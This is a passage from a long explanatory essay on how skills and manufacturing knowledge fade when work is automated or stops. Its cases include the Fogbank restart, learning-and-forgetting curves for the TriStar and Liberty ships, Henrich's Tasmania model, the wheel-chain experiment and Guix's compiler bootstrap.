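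Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Operators have to take over only when something unusual is happening, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may be closer to a beginner when their skill is most needed. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large, and the operator then has to deal with all of it at once.

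She also saw that the problem might take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and they rely on what they learned then. Their successors never had that practice. At Liuzhou, a worker who still tightens screws probably knows how it feels when one goes in crooked. After 20 years of automatic tightening, perhaps nobody in the building will know that feeling, which can't be learned from a torque log.

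Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or training them on simulators, though she admitted that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. Her final irony was that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Her paper was an argument, not an experiment, but a medical study has since measured something similar. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined the records of four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. After the clinics introduced it, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had its help.

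To see how well doctors did without AI once they were used to having it, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

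Something other than deskilling might explain the drop in detection. The study was observational, and the patients before and after were different people. The clinics were also much busier afterwards, with 1,382 colonoscopies in three months compared with 795, so the doctors may have been tired. The detection rate with AI switched on is the hardest figure to explain by deskilling. At 25.3%, it was also lower than the rate the doctors had managed on their own a few months earlier, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

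The study therefore makes a rapid loss of skill plausible but does not prove it. Even if the loss was real, it might have been a lapse of attention that a doctor could correct in a week rather than a loss of ability. The researchers did not follow the doctors through a longer period without AI, so nobody knows whether their detection rate would have recovered.

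## Fogbank and the TriStar: manufacturing knowledge lost when production stopped

The Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, but when a factory closes, its staff stop the work completely, sometimes for years. The US government stopped making Fogbank, the code name for a material used in nuclear warheads, around 1990. It decided in 2000 that it needed more, and didn't have a working process again until 2008.

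Fogbank's composition, use and method of manufacture are secret, but officials have revealed a few details. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, calling it "interstage material" in 2007. Outside experts conclude that it sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The NNSA needed Fogbank because it planned to refurbish old W76 warheads, which submarines carry on Trident missiles, to last another 20 to 30 years.

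### Eight years to restart production

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated what went wrong. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the NNSA had kept few records of how the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost everyone with expertise in making it had retired or left. The production buildings had closed, and only a pilot plant for small test batches survived.

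The NNSA knew in 2000 that this was one of the biggest risks to the W76 programme. It planned three precautions, but none went as intended.

| Precaution | What happened |
|---|---|
| Open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process | It opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning |
| Practise in the pilot plant during construction | Work ran from 2000 to 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other warheads. It resumed in 2004, but staff did less than planned |
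| Develop a substitute that was easier to make | The NNSA dropped the idea early on and returned to it only in March 2007 |

The new plant was late partly because its schedule had no slack and the NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. It was also the first new manufacturing plant at Y-12 in 30 years, and GAO thought the lack of recent experience in managing construction had made problems more likely. The site was therefore out of practice at building factories as well as at making Fogbank.

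The NNSA dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It had warned against this assumption in its own review of an earlier warhead programme. It also had better reasons, because computer models weren't yet good enough to show that a substitute would behave the same way, and the Navy wanted the material that had been through nuclear tests.

In March 2007, the NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which failed to rescue the schedule, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million:

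- $22 million to fix the production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute
- $24 million to keep the Pantex plant, which assembles the warheads, on standby

The NNSA spent slightly more on keeping one plant ready to work than on fixing the process at the other. The standby cost included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

### An impurity nobody had recorded

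Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American warheads, published its own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* later in 2009. According to The War Zone's summary, the new team reconstructed the process from historical records and followed it in a plant that met modern health and safety standards. The result was purer than the original Fogbank, but the existing warheads needed a material with the old level of impurity. The NNSA had to revise the process to make the material less pure before it could certify it in 2008.

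The original makers did not know that a later stage of production depended on the impurity. Their purification methods happened to leave enough of it behind. They never tested for it or set a limit on it, so it wasn't in the instructions. The records could therefore be accurate about every step the first team deliberately took and still be insufficient to make Fogbank.

This gap differs from tacit knowledge, which somebody has but hasn't written down. If every retired worker had come back to Y-12, they might have restored the old process by habit, but none could have explained why the purer material failed. In the terms used for the ballpoint pen, the first team had working process knowledge but an incomplete design rationale, whereas somebody once knew why the pen cap had a hole in it.

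The gap in the records did no harm until the process changed. Cleaner ingredients look like an improvement, and nothing in the records would have given an engineer, or a program told to raise purity, a reason to avoid them. The robot factory at Liuzhou records the torque on every screw. A Fogbank plant that kept similarly detailed records might have recorded the impurity, but only if somebody had thought to install an instrument that measured it.

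However, the NNSA's checks showed that something was wrong with the batches before any of the material went into a finished warhead. The checks did not show why, and finding the reason took scientists who could investigate the material itself. The old warheads also still contained the original, working Fogbank.

The NNSA denied that it had ever lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. In an August 2009 statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blamed some of its trouble on the decision to close the plant in the early 1990s and the retirement of experienced staff, and described the rest as the normal difficulty of starting up a complex process. It also claimed that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than" the old.

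That denial is hard to reconcile with GAO's account, in which the NNSA recognised at the outset that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities. But the two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a recipe. The NNSA still had a list of steps, or enough to piece one together, because its staff rebuilt a process from historical records. But nobody had ever written down a recipe that would produce the right material in a new plant.

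A commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO's findings pointed to poor planning and incompetence at least as much as to a shortage of trained staff. GAO does say that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay in the whole programme. The team had to relearn the process because knowledge had been lost, but bad management left them too little time to do it. With another year of trial runs, they might have found the impurity in time.

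Politics also affects how people tell the story. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that supporters of a new warhead design had used the Fogbank trouble to argue that the old warheads couldn't be maintained indefinitely. The group, which hopes for eventual disarmament, draws the opposite lesson, that recovery only needed "some emphasis". That seems to understate the effort, since recovery took eight years and a "Code Blue".

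### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Fogbank looks like a test of an argument that two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh made five years before the restart. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends partly on skill that people carry with them. They disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in the textbooks. If design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, they argued, the weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense", and anyone who started again would be partly reinventing them rather than copying them.

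Their argument depends on how much knowledge can be written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge, which allows that some of it may be impossible to write down. That part has to pass from person to person, so a state that stole every blueprint would get only the explicit knowledge, which people had put into words or symbols.

MacKenzie and Spinardi used the first atomic bomb as evidence. In a summary of their work for The Independent, they write that the physicists expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

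This shows that theory was not enough, but not that the missing knowledge was tacit. Much of what those staff learned went into drawings and reports. Later bomb programmes are better evidence, because they started with some of the explicit knowledge. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies and still took four years after the war to test its first bomb. But it also had to produce plutonium in that time, so the difficulty of learning a craft from documents can't explain the whole delay.

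The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that scientists at weapons laboratories in New Mexico and California were compiling an archive, the Knowledge Preservation Project, because they too feared that without it the country might be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years. An archive of designers' knowledge may leave out what a production team knows. Fogbank was made in a factory in Tennessee, and five years after the article the NNSA was still short of records on how to make it.

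Even full records are useful only if someone knows they exist and understands enough to see why they matter. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in today's American warheads, and Los Alamos National Laboratory says every step was documented. After the plant shut in 1989, the records were boxed up in a vault and nearly forgotten. The laboratory's knowledge management team now films experienced staff, but one member thinks a lot of information still exists only in people's heads.

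An obvious objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that a team made up largely of newcomers recovered the Fogbank process from incomplete records. Their product was, by the NNSA's account, at least as good as the original, and they learned something that the first team hadn't known. If tacit knowledge were as important as the sociologists claimed, one might expect the newcomers to have failed, or at least to have taken much longer.

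MacKenzie and Spinardi expected lost skill to be reinvented, so the reply weakens a claim they didn't make, that such skill is gone for good. The Fogbank restart took eight years and turned up an unknown requirement, which makes it closer to reinvention than to copying. Their argument was also about designing weapons, whereas the NNSA had to manufacture one material for a design it already had and didn't have to judge whether a new bomb would work.

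The NNSA also had the advantage of some records, a surviving pilot plant, three national laboratories and a government willing to pay. Most importantly, the need for Fogbank arose about a decade after production ended, when the scientific community that had grown up around the weapons still existed. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats such communities as something that governments could deliberately take apart. It includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse, along with the break-up of the institutions and supplies behind the weapons. On that view, Fogbank is an example of recovery after a country closed one building but kept the rest of the system.

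If robots took over a whole industry, people might also lose the related skills that the NNSA could still draw on. Relearning one process would be much harder if people no longer ran the neighbouring factories or trained chemists for other work.

### How fast a company forgets

Fogbank is a single case, and most of its details are secret. To measure forgetting, economists need a product that a company makes many times, with a record of how much work each unit took. Lockheed's TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner, is a good example. Lockheed built 250 of them between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s and never made another airliner.

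Aircraft makers have known since the 1930s that each aeroplane takes fewer hours of labour than the one before. The usual learning curve relates hours to the total number built so far, so the hours should keep falling as that total rises. The hours needed for each TriStar fell at first, but rose again after orders declined and Lockheed cut production from around 40 aircraft a year in the mid-1970s to around ten a few years later.

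The economist Lanier Benkard explained this in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) by letting experience fade. In his model, a company starts each month with a share of the experience it had a month earlier, plus whatever it has built since:

E(next month) = δ × E(this month) + q(this month)

E is the stock of experience, counted in aircraft, q is the number of aircraft built in the month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, nobody forgets anything and the formula becomes the ordinary learning curve. Benkard estimated δ at about 0.96 for Lockheed.

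A loss of 4% a month compounds into a large one. Suppose a company has the equivalent of 100 aircraft's worth of experience and stops production completely, so that q is zero. After one month it has 96 left, and after two about 92. After a year it has 100 × 0.96¹², or about 61. Half is gone after about 17 months, and after three years only 100 × 0.96³⁶, or about 23, is left.

A company can lose experience even while it keeps producing. At a steady rate of production, experience levels off at q/(1 − δ), where each month's new aircraft just replace the experience that fades. With δ at 0.96, that is 25 times the monthly output, so a company that builds three aircraft a month can never accumulate more than 75 aircraft's worth of experience. If it then slows to one a month, its experience falls towards 25, reaching about 56 after a year. Lockheed had roughly this problem.

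The effect of losing experience depends on how steep the learning curve is. If the hours per aircraft fall by 20% each time experience doubles, a common rule of thumb for aircraft, a company whose experience shrinks to 61% needs about 17% more hours per aircraft, and one left with 23% needs about 60% more. It can still build the aeroplane, but more slowly and expensively. Benkard measured this loss of efficiency. He did not directly measure the point at which a company can't make the product at all, as happened for a while with Fogbank.

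He also found that experience with the earlier TriStars carried over only partly to the L-1011-500, a shorter version that Lockheed introduced in the late 1970s. So people's knowledge can become less useful when the product changes, even if they forget nothing. For machines that redesign their successors, this may matter more than forgetting. The new TriStar also arrived while production was slow, so it's hard to tell how much of the extra work came from forgetting and how much from the change of model.

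### The Liberty ships

American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. Many yards built nearly the same ship at different speeds, which let Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple compare them in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). Their results suggested that a yard kept only about 75% of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would have about 3% of it left after a year.

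The claim that a shipyard could forget nearly everything in a year is hard to believe, and Peter Thompson found much slower forgetting when he studied new data from the yards in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007). He had already shown that some of the apparent learning in these yards came from new equipment and a decline in the quality of the ships. A yard's hours per ship can rise or fall for many reasons unrelated to memory, so an estimate of forgetting is only as good as the researcher's account of those reasons.

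Small differences in the monthly rate have a very large effect over a few years. In the table, 75% is close to the first Liberty ship estimate and 96% is Benkard's figure for the TriStar. The other two rows are for comparison.

| Kept each month | Left after one year | Left after three years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3% | less than 0.01% | 2.4 months |
| 90% | 28% | 2% | 6.6 months |
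| 96% | 61% | 23% | 17 months |
| 99% | 89% | 70% | 5.7 years |

The three-year column is an extrapolation in every row. Lockheed slowed production but didn't halt it for three years and then resume, and the shipyards were busy for most of the war. The formula also assumes that experience fades at a constant rate. Skills might instead fade quickly at first and then level off, with the basics lasting for decades, or they might hold up well until the last few experts retire in the same year.

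When robots take over production, the factory keeps making things, so the experience stored in its machines and software can keep growing. But the people who used to do the work no longer produce anything, so their q is zero. If their experience fades at the TriStar rate, 38% is left after two years, which is one machine generation of the lunar factory designed for NASA. After ten years, or five machine generations, less than 1% is left.

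The same formula suggests that a little hand-building could preserve at least the manual skill. At the TriStar rate, a team that builds one robot a month by hand can maintain 25 robots' worth of experience indefinitely. UBTECH plans to make over 800 a month at Liuzhou, so the team would build about one robot in 800. Lisanne Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the plant by hand for part of every shift follows the same reasoning. But the team would have to switch to each new model as the design changed, and its members would have to stay or train their replacements. Over several human generations, people might still pass on the technique without understanding why it works.

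The formula leaves out factors that mattered for Fogbank. Production stopped for about a decade, so at the TriStar rate less than 1% of the experience should have remained when the NNSA decided to start again. The team still succeeded, because records and general scientific training don't fade by 4% a month. But the team was delayed because it didn't know about the impurity, and that knowledge was not part of the lost experience. Even a skilled worker who had practised the old process every day since 1989 would not have known about it.

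## Tasmanian tools and the wheel experiment: techniques passed on without understanding

A community can lose a skill that its members still practise every day. Learners rarely copy a teacher perfectly, so most end up a little less skilled than their teacher. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that a large community makes up for this because a few of its many learners will surpass their teacher, but a small community may not have any who do.

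### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich's model follows a skill, such as making fishing nets, that N people learn in each generation:

1. Every learner tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation.
2. Copying is hard, so the most common result falls short of the best net-maker's skill by an amount a.
3. The results vary, and b measures how widely. Through luck or a useful experiment, a few learners become better than the person they copied.
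4. The next generation copies whoever is now the best.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. The best of N people on such a curve is, on average, b(0.577 + ln N) above the most common level. Here ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. Each generation loses a through poor copying and gains b(0.577 + ln N) by choosing the best person to copy, so its average skill changes by

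−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The loss and the gain cancel out when N = exp(a/b − 0.577). If a is seven times b, N is about 616 learners, and about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person they copied. With fewer learners than that, skill falls in each generation even though everybody copies the best person available.

The table shows how the number of learners needed rises with the difficulty of the skill. The last two columns give the change in average skill per generation, in units of b.

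| a/b | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 200 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

A fall in the number of learners therefore harms difficult skills first, while easy ones can go on improving. A wider spread of attempts produces more lucky successes. If everybody makes the same mistakes, b is small and extra learners add little.

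A single brilliant net-maker can't rescue a skill in a community that is too small, because most of her pupils will be worse than she was and there are too few of them for one to match her. Henrich points out that people could reinvent a skill many times and lose it each time without leaving a trace for archaeologists.

### The evidence from Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge connected it to Australia, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived on the island, and their toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres away across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and canoes of sewn bark. Henrich puts N for Tasmania at 800 to 1,000, because men and women did different work and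 he excludes children.

Some of the difference seems to come from lost techniques. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 stone tools for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear from the record. Fish bones disappear at about the same time, and Tasmanians were later surprised to see Europeans catching fish and refused to eat any. Their stone tools, meanwhile, became finer, and the model allows an easier skill to improve in this way.

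Other researchers have suggested that Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because neither was worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate and had both. They also made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

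The evidence on fishing is weaker than it looks. The archaeologist Everett Bassett proposed that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich answers that the later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones, and that the model doesn't depend on fishing.

The larger dispute is over whether Tasmanian technology declined at all. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeological record that concluded it did not. According to the review, Tasmanians lost some simple bone tools but later made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes, which would be the opposite of what the model predicts.

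Critics also object to the model's assumptions. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had allowed for this, calculating that if people copy their parents some of the time and the best practitioner the rest of the time, skill changes more slowly but the number of learners needed stays the same. But in simulations by Vaesen and his colleagues, the link between population size and skill vanished if people learned only from a parent or copied whatever was most common. If people copied at random, the link held only within a certain range of population sizes.

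Another objection is that the model equates difficulty with complexity. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less if complexity means how strongly a technology's parts depend on one another. That definition suits a factory rather well, since changing one part often forces changes to others.

Comparisons between societies haven't settled the matter. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, examined 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more numerous and more complex tools. Three years later, Mark Collard co-wrote Vaesen and colleagues' attack on the population theory. Tasmania is therefore poor evidence that small populations lose skills because of their size. Henrich's model still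 shows how this could happen, if people learn roughly as he describes.

### A trade after machines take it over

For a trade, N is the number of people who still learn it and can learn from one another. Suppose that 4,000 people assemble gearboxes by hand, that a/b for the skill is 7, and that machines then take over all but 200 of the jobs. Average skill, which had been rising by 1.9b per generation, now falls by 1.1b per generation. This differs from the forgetting at Lockheed when production slowed, because the remaining 200 people might still work full time.

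Secrecy between companies could damage skills as much as job losses. A thousand assemblers who share their methods are enough to maintain a skill with an a/b of 7. If the same thousand are split evenly among five companies that share nothing, each company has only 200 learners and the skill declines in all of them.

The model also suggests that restoring a lost trade takes more than finding one expert. Henrich cites an early anthropologist's report that people in the Banks Islands, in the Pacific, lost the skill of making canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, those on the largest island had begun to recover it, but their canoes were cruder than the old ones and still couldn't travel beyond the local islands. To get its gearbox assemblers back, a country might have to train hundreds of people and give them enough work to stay in the trade.

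These examples are only illustrations, because nobody has measured a and b for assembling gearboxes. Henrich hoped that experiments with ancient techniques would supply such figures for different tools. There are other reasons for caution too:

- Engineers can study drawings, films and the finished product, which should reduce the copying loss. Henrich's learners have only other people to watch.
- A small group can practise more. Vaesen and colleagues argue that this could make up for the loss of gifted members, though people need a reason to practise work that a machine already does.
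- More people to learn from is not always better. In a paper-plane experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over the generations when each participant learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four. The extra planes may have been too much to remember.

The assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner is more plausible for a modern trade than for a band of foragers, because an apprentice can watch the world's best assembler on video.

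The machines themselves would not need a minimum population to maintain their skill. In Henrich's model, a and b are both zero when copying is perfect, so skill neither falls nor rises. A factory that copies its description with good error correction comes close to perfect copying.

### Faster wheels without better understanding

Henrich's model tracks how well people do something, not whether they know why it works. Maxime Derex and three colleagues ran an experiment in Lille, published in 2019, to test whether a technology could improve from one person to the next without anyone understanding it better.

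Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements. Participants set the positions on a computer, and an experimenter moved the weights. Each person had five attempts and saw the wheel's speed after each one.

A wheel's speed depended on where its weights were placed. Weights close to the hub make a wheel easier to spin. Weights further out at the top and on the downhill side give it a better start but make it harder to spin. The fastest wheels balanced a good start against ease of spinning.

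The researchers arranged 70 people, mostly students, in 14 chains of five. Everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and the speeds they produced. Payment depended partly on how the next person did, which gave everyone a reason to pass on good arrangements.

After the five attempts, each participant took a test of understanding. For each of ten pairs of wheels, they had to say which wheel would be faster or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs covered the effect of moving weights towards the hub, and the other five covered the effect of placing them off-centre.

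| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt, in metres per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 | about 154 at best |
| Correct answers out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 | 3.3 by guessing |

The time to cover the track fell from about 29 seconds to about 25, but the test scores stayed almost the same. The researchers estimated that scores fell by 0.04 of a question per generation, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.34 to a rise of 0.25. At the top of that range, the fifth person would have answered one more question correctly than the first, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest gain in understanding.

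The participants had some idea of how wheels behave and relied on the speed readings for the rest. They scored better than guessers and mostly avoided hopeless arrangements. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not on the team, as saying that "learners do not tinker at random".

The wheel experiment complicates the argument about robots, because people often use and improve things they only partly understand. Poor understanding of a future factory would be a loss only if people had once understood it better. The participants also kept control of the wheel despite their poor understanding. They could change it whenever they liked, and a bad choice lost them only a few seconds and a little money. A change to a factory could be much harder to undo.

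### What the written theories did

Another 70 people, again in 14 chains, did the same task but could also pass on a written explanation. Each explanation had to be shorter than 340 characters and complete the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". If explanations help, these chains should have produced faster wheels or better test scores.

The speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Understanding barely changed along the chains, although the last people in them scored slightly better than those without theories. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one that correctly explained only the effect of weights near the hub, and 17 one that explained only the effect of off-centre weights. Six received both explanations, and the other 18 received neither.

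Compared with people who inherited no theory, people who inherited half of the explanation did better on the questions it covered and worse on the others. This seems to be because the explanation changed what they tried. Those who read that weights should be near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an off-centre weight does. Some participants without a theory also happened to build only balanced wheels, and they had the same gap in their understanding.

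The same thing could happen with design documentation. Suppose a file lists only one reason for a bracket's thickness, that it must carry a heavy load, when the thickness also prevents a vibration. An engineer who wants to save metal might test a thinner bracket only for strength. Without the file, she might have run a wider range of tests. A true but incomplete rationale can therefore make engineers less likely to discover what it omits than if they had no rationale.

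However, the people who wrote the wheel theories were beginners who had made five attempts and had very little space to write in. Engineers who have spent years on a product should do better. The comparison also came from an exploratory analysis of small groups, and the gains and losses in understanding roughly cancelled out. The researchers expected greater losses for a technology that depends on many things at once, but this experiment didn't test that.

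### The replies from Lyon and Gothenburg

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test had hidden some of the participants' understanding. One of its three options, "no difference", was never the right answer, but participants might have assumed that each option would be right about a third of the time. Their paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, describes how they rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests. Each had 24 questions with four possible answers, none of them "no difference". They also added a control group that took the tests without using the wheel.

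This time, understanding increased as the wheels got faster, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) reported in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. They concluded that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave, helps people acquire and improve a technology as well as understand it. The flaw they found in the Lille test would probably have lowered everyone's scores, so it can't easily explain why later participants did no better than earlier ones. But a ten-question test could miss a small improvement that a longer one would detect.

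A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). The test used the same ten pairs of wheels as in Lille but removed the "no difference" option. Test scores rose slightly along the chains but were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. The written theories, which the team marked out of four, improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels.

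The Gothenburg team argued that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. If so, the flat scores in Lille don't show that people had learned nothing about how the wheel worked. The theories are also an imperfect measure, because everyone after the first person in a chain had a predecessor's theory to read. Some of the improvement may have come from copying a good sentence and adding to it.

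The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In an earlier computer experiment, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that reasoning was important for innovation, but that groups could make more complex things than any individual could in the same time. The two sides still disagree about how much understanding people need and how much they pick up along the way.

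For the argument about robots, the most worrying result comes from Lyon. According to Högberg and colleagues, people there who worked on the wheel alone, with no help from others, also came to understand it better, while people who never used it understood less. If people come to understand a technology by handling it, they lose that chance when machines take over the work, however good the documentation is.

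The documentation might get worse too. In Gothenburg, the quality of the theories fell in the fifth generation, whose members knew that nobody would read what they wrote. The researchers attributed this to a lack of motivation. That is only a guess, but engineers who write manuals for work that no person will do again could lack motivation for the same reason.

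## Compilers that compile themselves

For decades, programmers have used tools that build their own successors. A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. Since a compiler is a program, it needs another compiler to translate it. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, partly because they know that language well. They build version 2 with version 1, version 3 with version 2, and so on. Today's binary is the latest in a long line, and its source code is of little use to someone who has none of these binaries.

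Given a computer and its own source code, a compiler can produce a working copy of itself, which no robot factory can do. But a person has to run the compiler, and people normally decide what to change in the next version.

### A number missing from the source code

Text files usually mark the end of a line with a character that computers store as the number 10. Programmers type this character as `\n`, and the compiler has to turn those two symbols into a 10. *Whence '\n'?*, a short essay, traces where the compiler for the programming language Rust gets that number. It follows the number through three generations of compilers, starting with one for an older language, OCaml.

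| Compiler | What its source code gives for `\n` | Where its binary gets the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OCaml compiler | The number 10 | Its own source code |
| Early Rust compiler, which programmers wrote in OCaml | `\n` | The OCaml compiler |
| Later Rust compiler, which programmers wrote in Rust | `\n` | An earlier Rust compiler |

The later Rust compiler's source code amounts to an instruction to replace `\n` with `\n`. This works only because the binary that compiles it already contains the number 10, the character code for a newline. Rust had reached version 1.81 when the essay appeared, so the number had passed from one binary to the next at least 81 times.

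Rust's source code does not give the number that `\n` stands for, and someone with only that code could not work it out. The omission does no harm, because anyone can look the number up in the OCaml source code or a published standard. The Fogbank records have a similar gap. The old purification process left in the necessary impurity, so nobody had to write it down.

The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that reading a compiler's source code is not enough to establish that the compiler is trustworthy if it was compiled by an earlier version of itself.

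Records of how a line of compilers began can also be lost. Much of the world's free software depends on GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection. The blog post *About Bootstrapping, and why it's important* found no history of how people compiled GCC's first versions, and guesses that they used simpler compilers of the time.

### Starting again from 357 bytes

In December 2016, participants at a summit on checking software builds founded a project called Bootstrappable Builds, which they announced in Reproducible Builds' *Bootstrapping II* (2016). They wanted to shrink the seed, the ready-made binaries that people have to accept because they can't build them from source code. Guix, a free operating system that usually runs on Linux, has since reduced its seed three times. Nieuwenhuizen gave the seed's sizes up to 2020 in *GNU Mes*, a conference talk that year.

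| Year | Guix's seed |
|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 250 MB |
| 2019 | 130 MB |
| 2020 | 60 MB |
| 2023 | 357 bytes, plus a 25 MB program that runs the first builds |

*The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a chapter of the Guix manual, describes the original 250 MB as next to impossible to inspect. The 357-byte program, hex0, is short enough for one person to check. It reads pairs of digits from a text file, skips comments, and writes one byte for each pair. On an ordinary PC processor, for example, the pair 58 is an instruction to take a number from the top of a stack in memory. The program is 714 digits long, and each digit corresponds directly to part of the binary, so Guix counts the program as source code too.

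Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), the project's announcement, describes how the rest of the system grows from this seed:

1. hex0 builds a series of slightly more capable tools, ending with M2-Planet, a compiler for simple programs in the language C.
2. M2-Planet builds Mes, which consists of about 5,000 lines of simple C and comes with a better C compiler.
3. Mes builds TinyCC, a small but fairly complete C compiler.
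4. TinyCC builds a version of GCC that is more than 20 years old, which then builds newer ones.

More than 22,000 software packages now depend on this chain. It restored people's ability to build GCC, but it uses Mes, which did not exist in the 1980s, so it does not show how GCC was originally built.

The developers still needed an old version of GCC. Since 2013, building GCC has required a compiler for C++, a more complicated language than C, and for many people the obvious choice is an earlier GCC. The developers avoided this dependence by starting with a version old enough to need only a C compiler. But that version doesn't support RISC-V, a newer family of processors, because GCC added RISC-V support only after it began requiring C++. One contributor, Ekaitz Zarraga, had to add the support to an old version himself.

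According to Guix, the developers of the GNU tools had already put much of this practice in place in the early 1990s, but people later forgot it, even though the source code was public. This apparently happened because a working binary was always available and few people had a reason to build without one. People could recover the practice because old releases had survived and enough people could still read them. The project's community had two people six years before 2023, when about 100 people were in its chat channel.

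### Checking one compiler with another

Reproducible builds let other people compile the same source code and get exactly the same binary, which makes it more convincing that the binary came from that code. *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) explains that identical source code often produces different binaries because the build process inserts the time, the user's details or random values. Programmers can fix the time problem by giving every build the same date.

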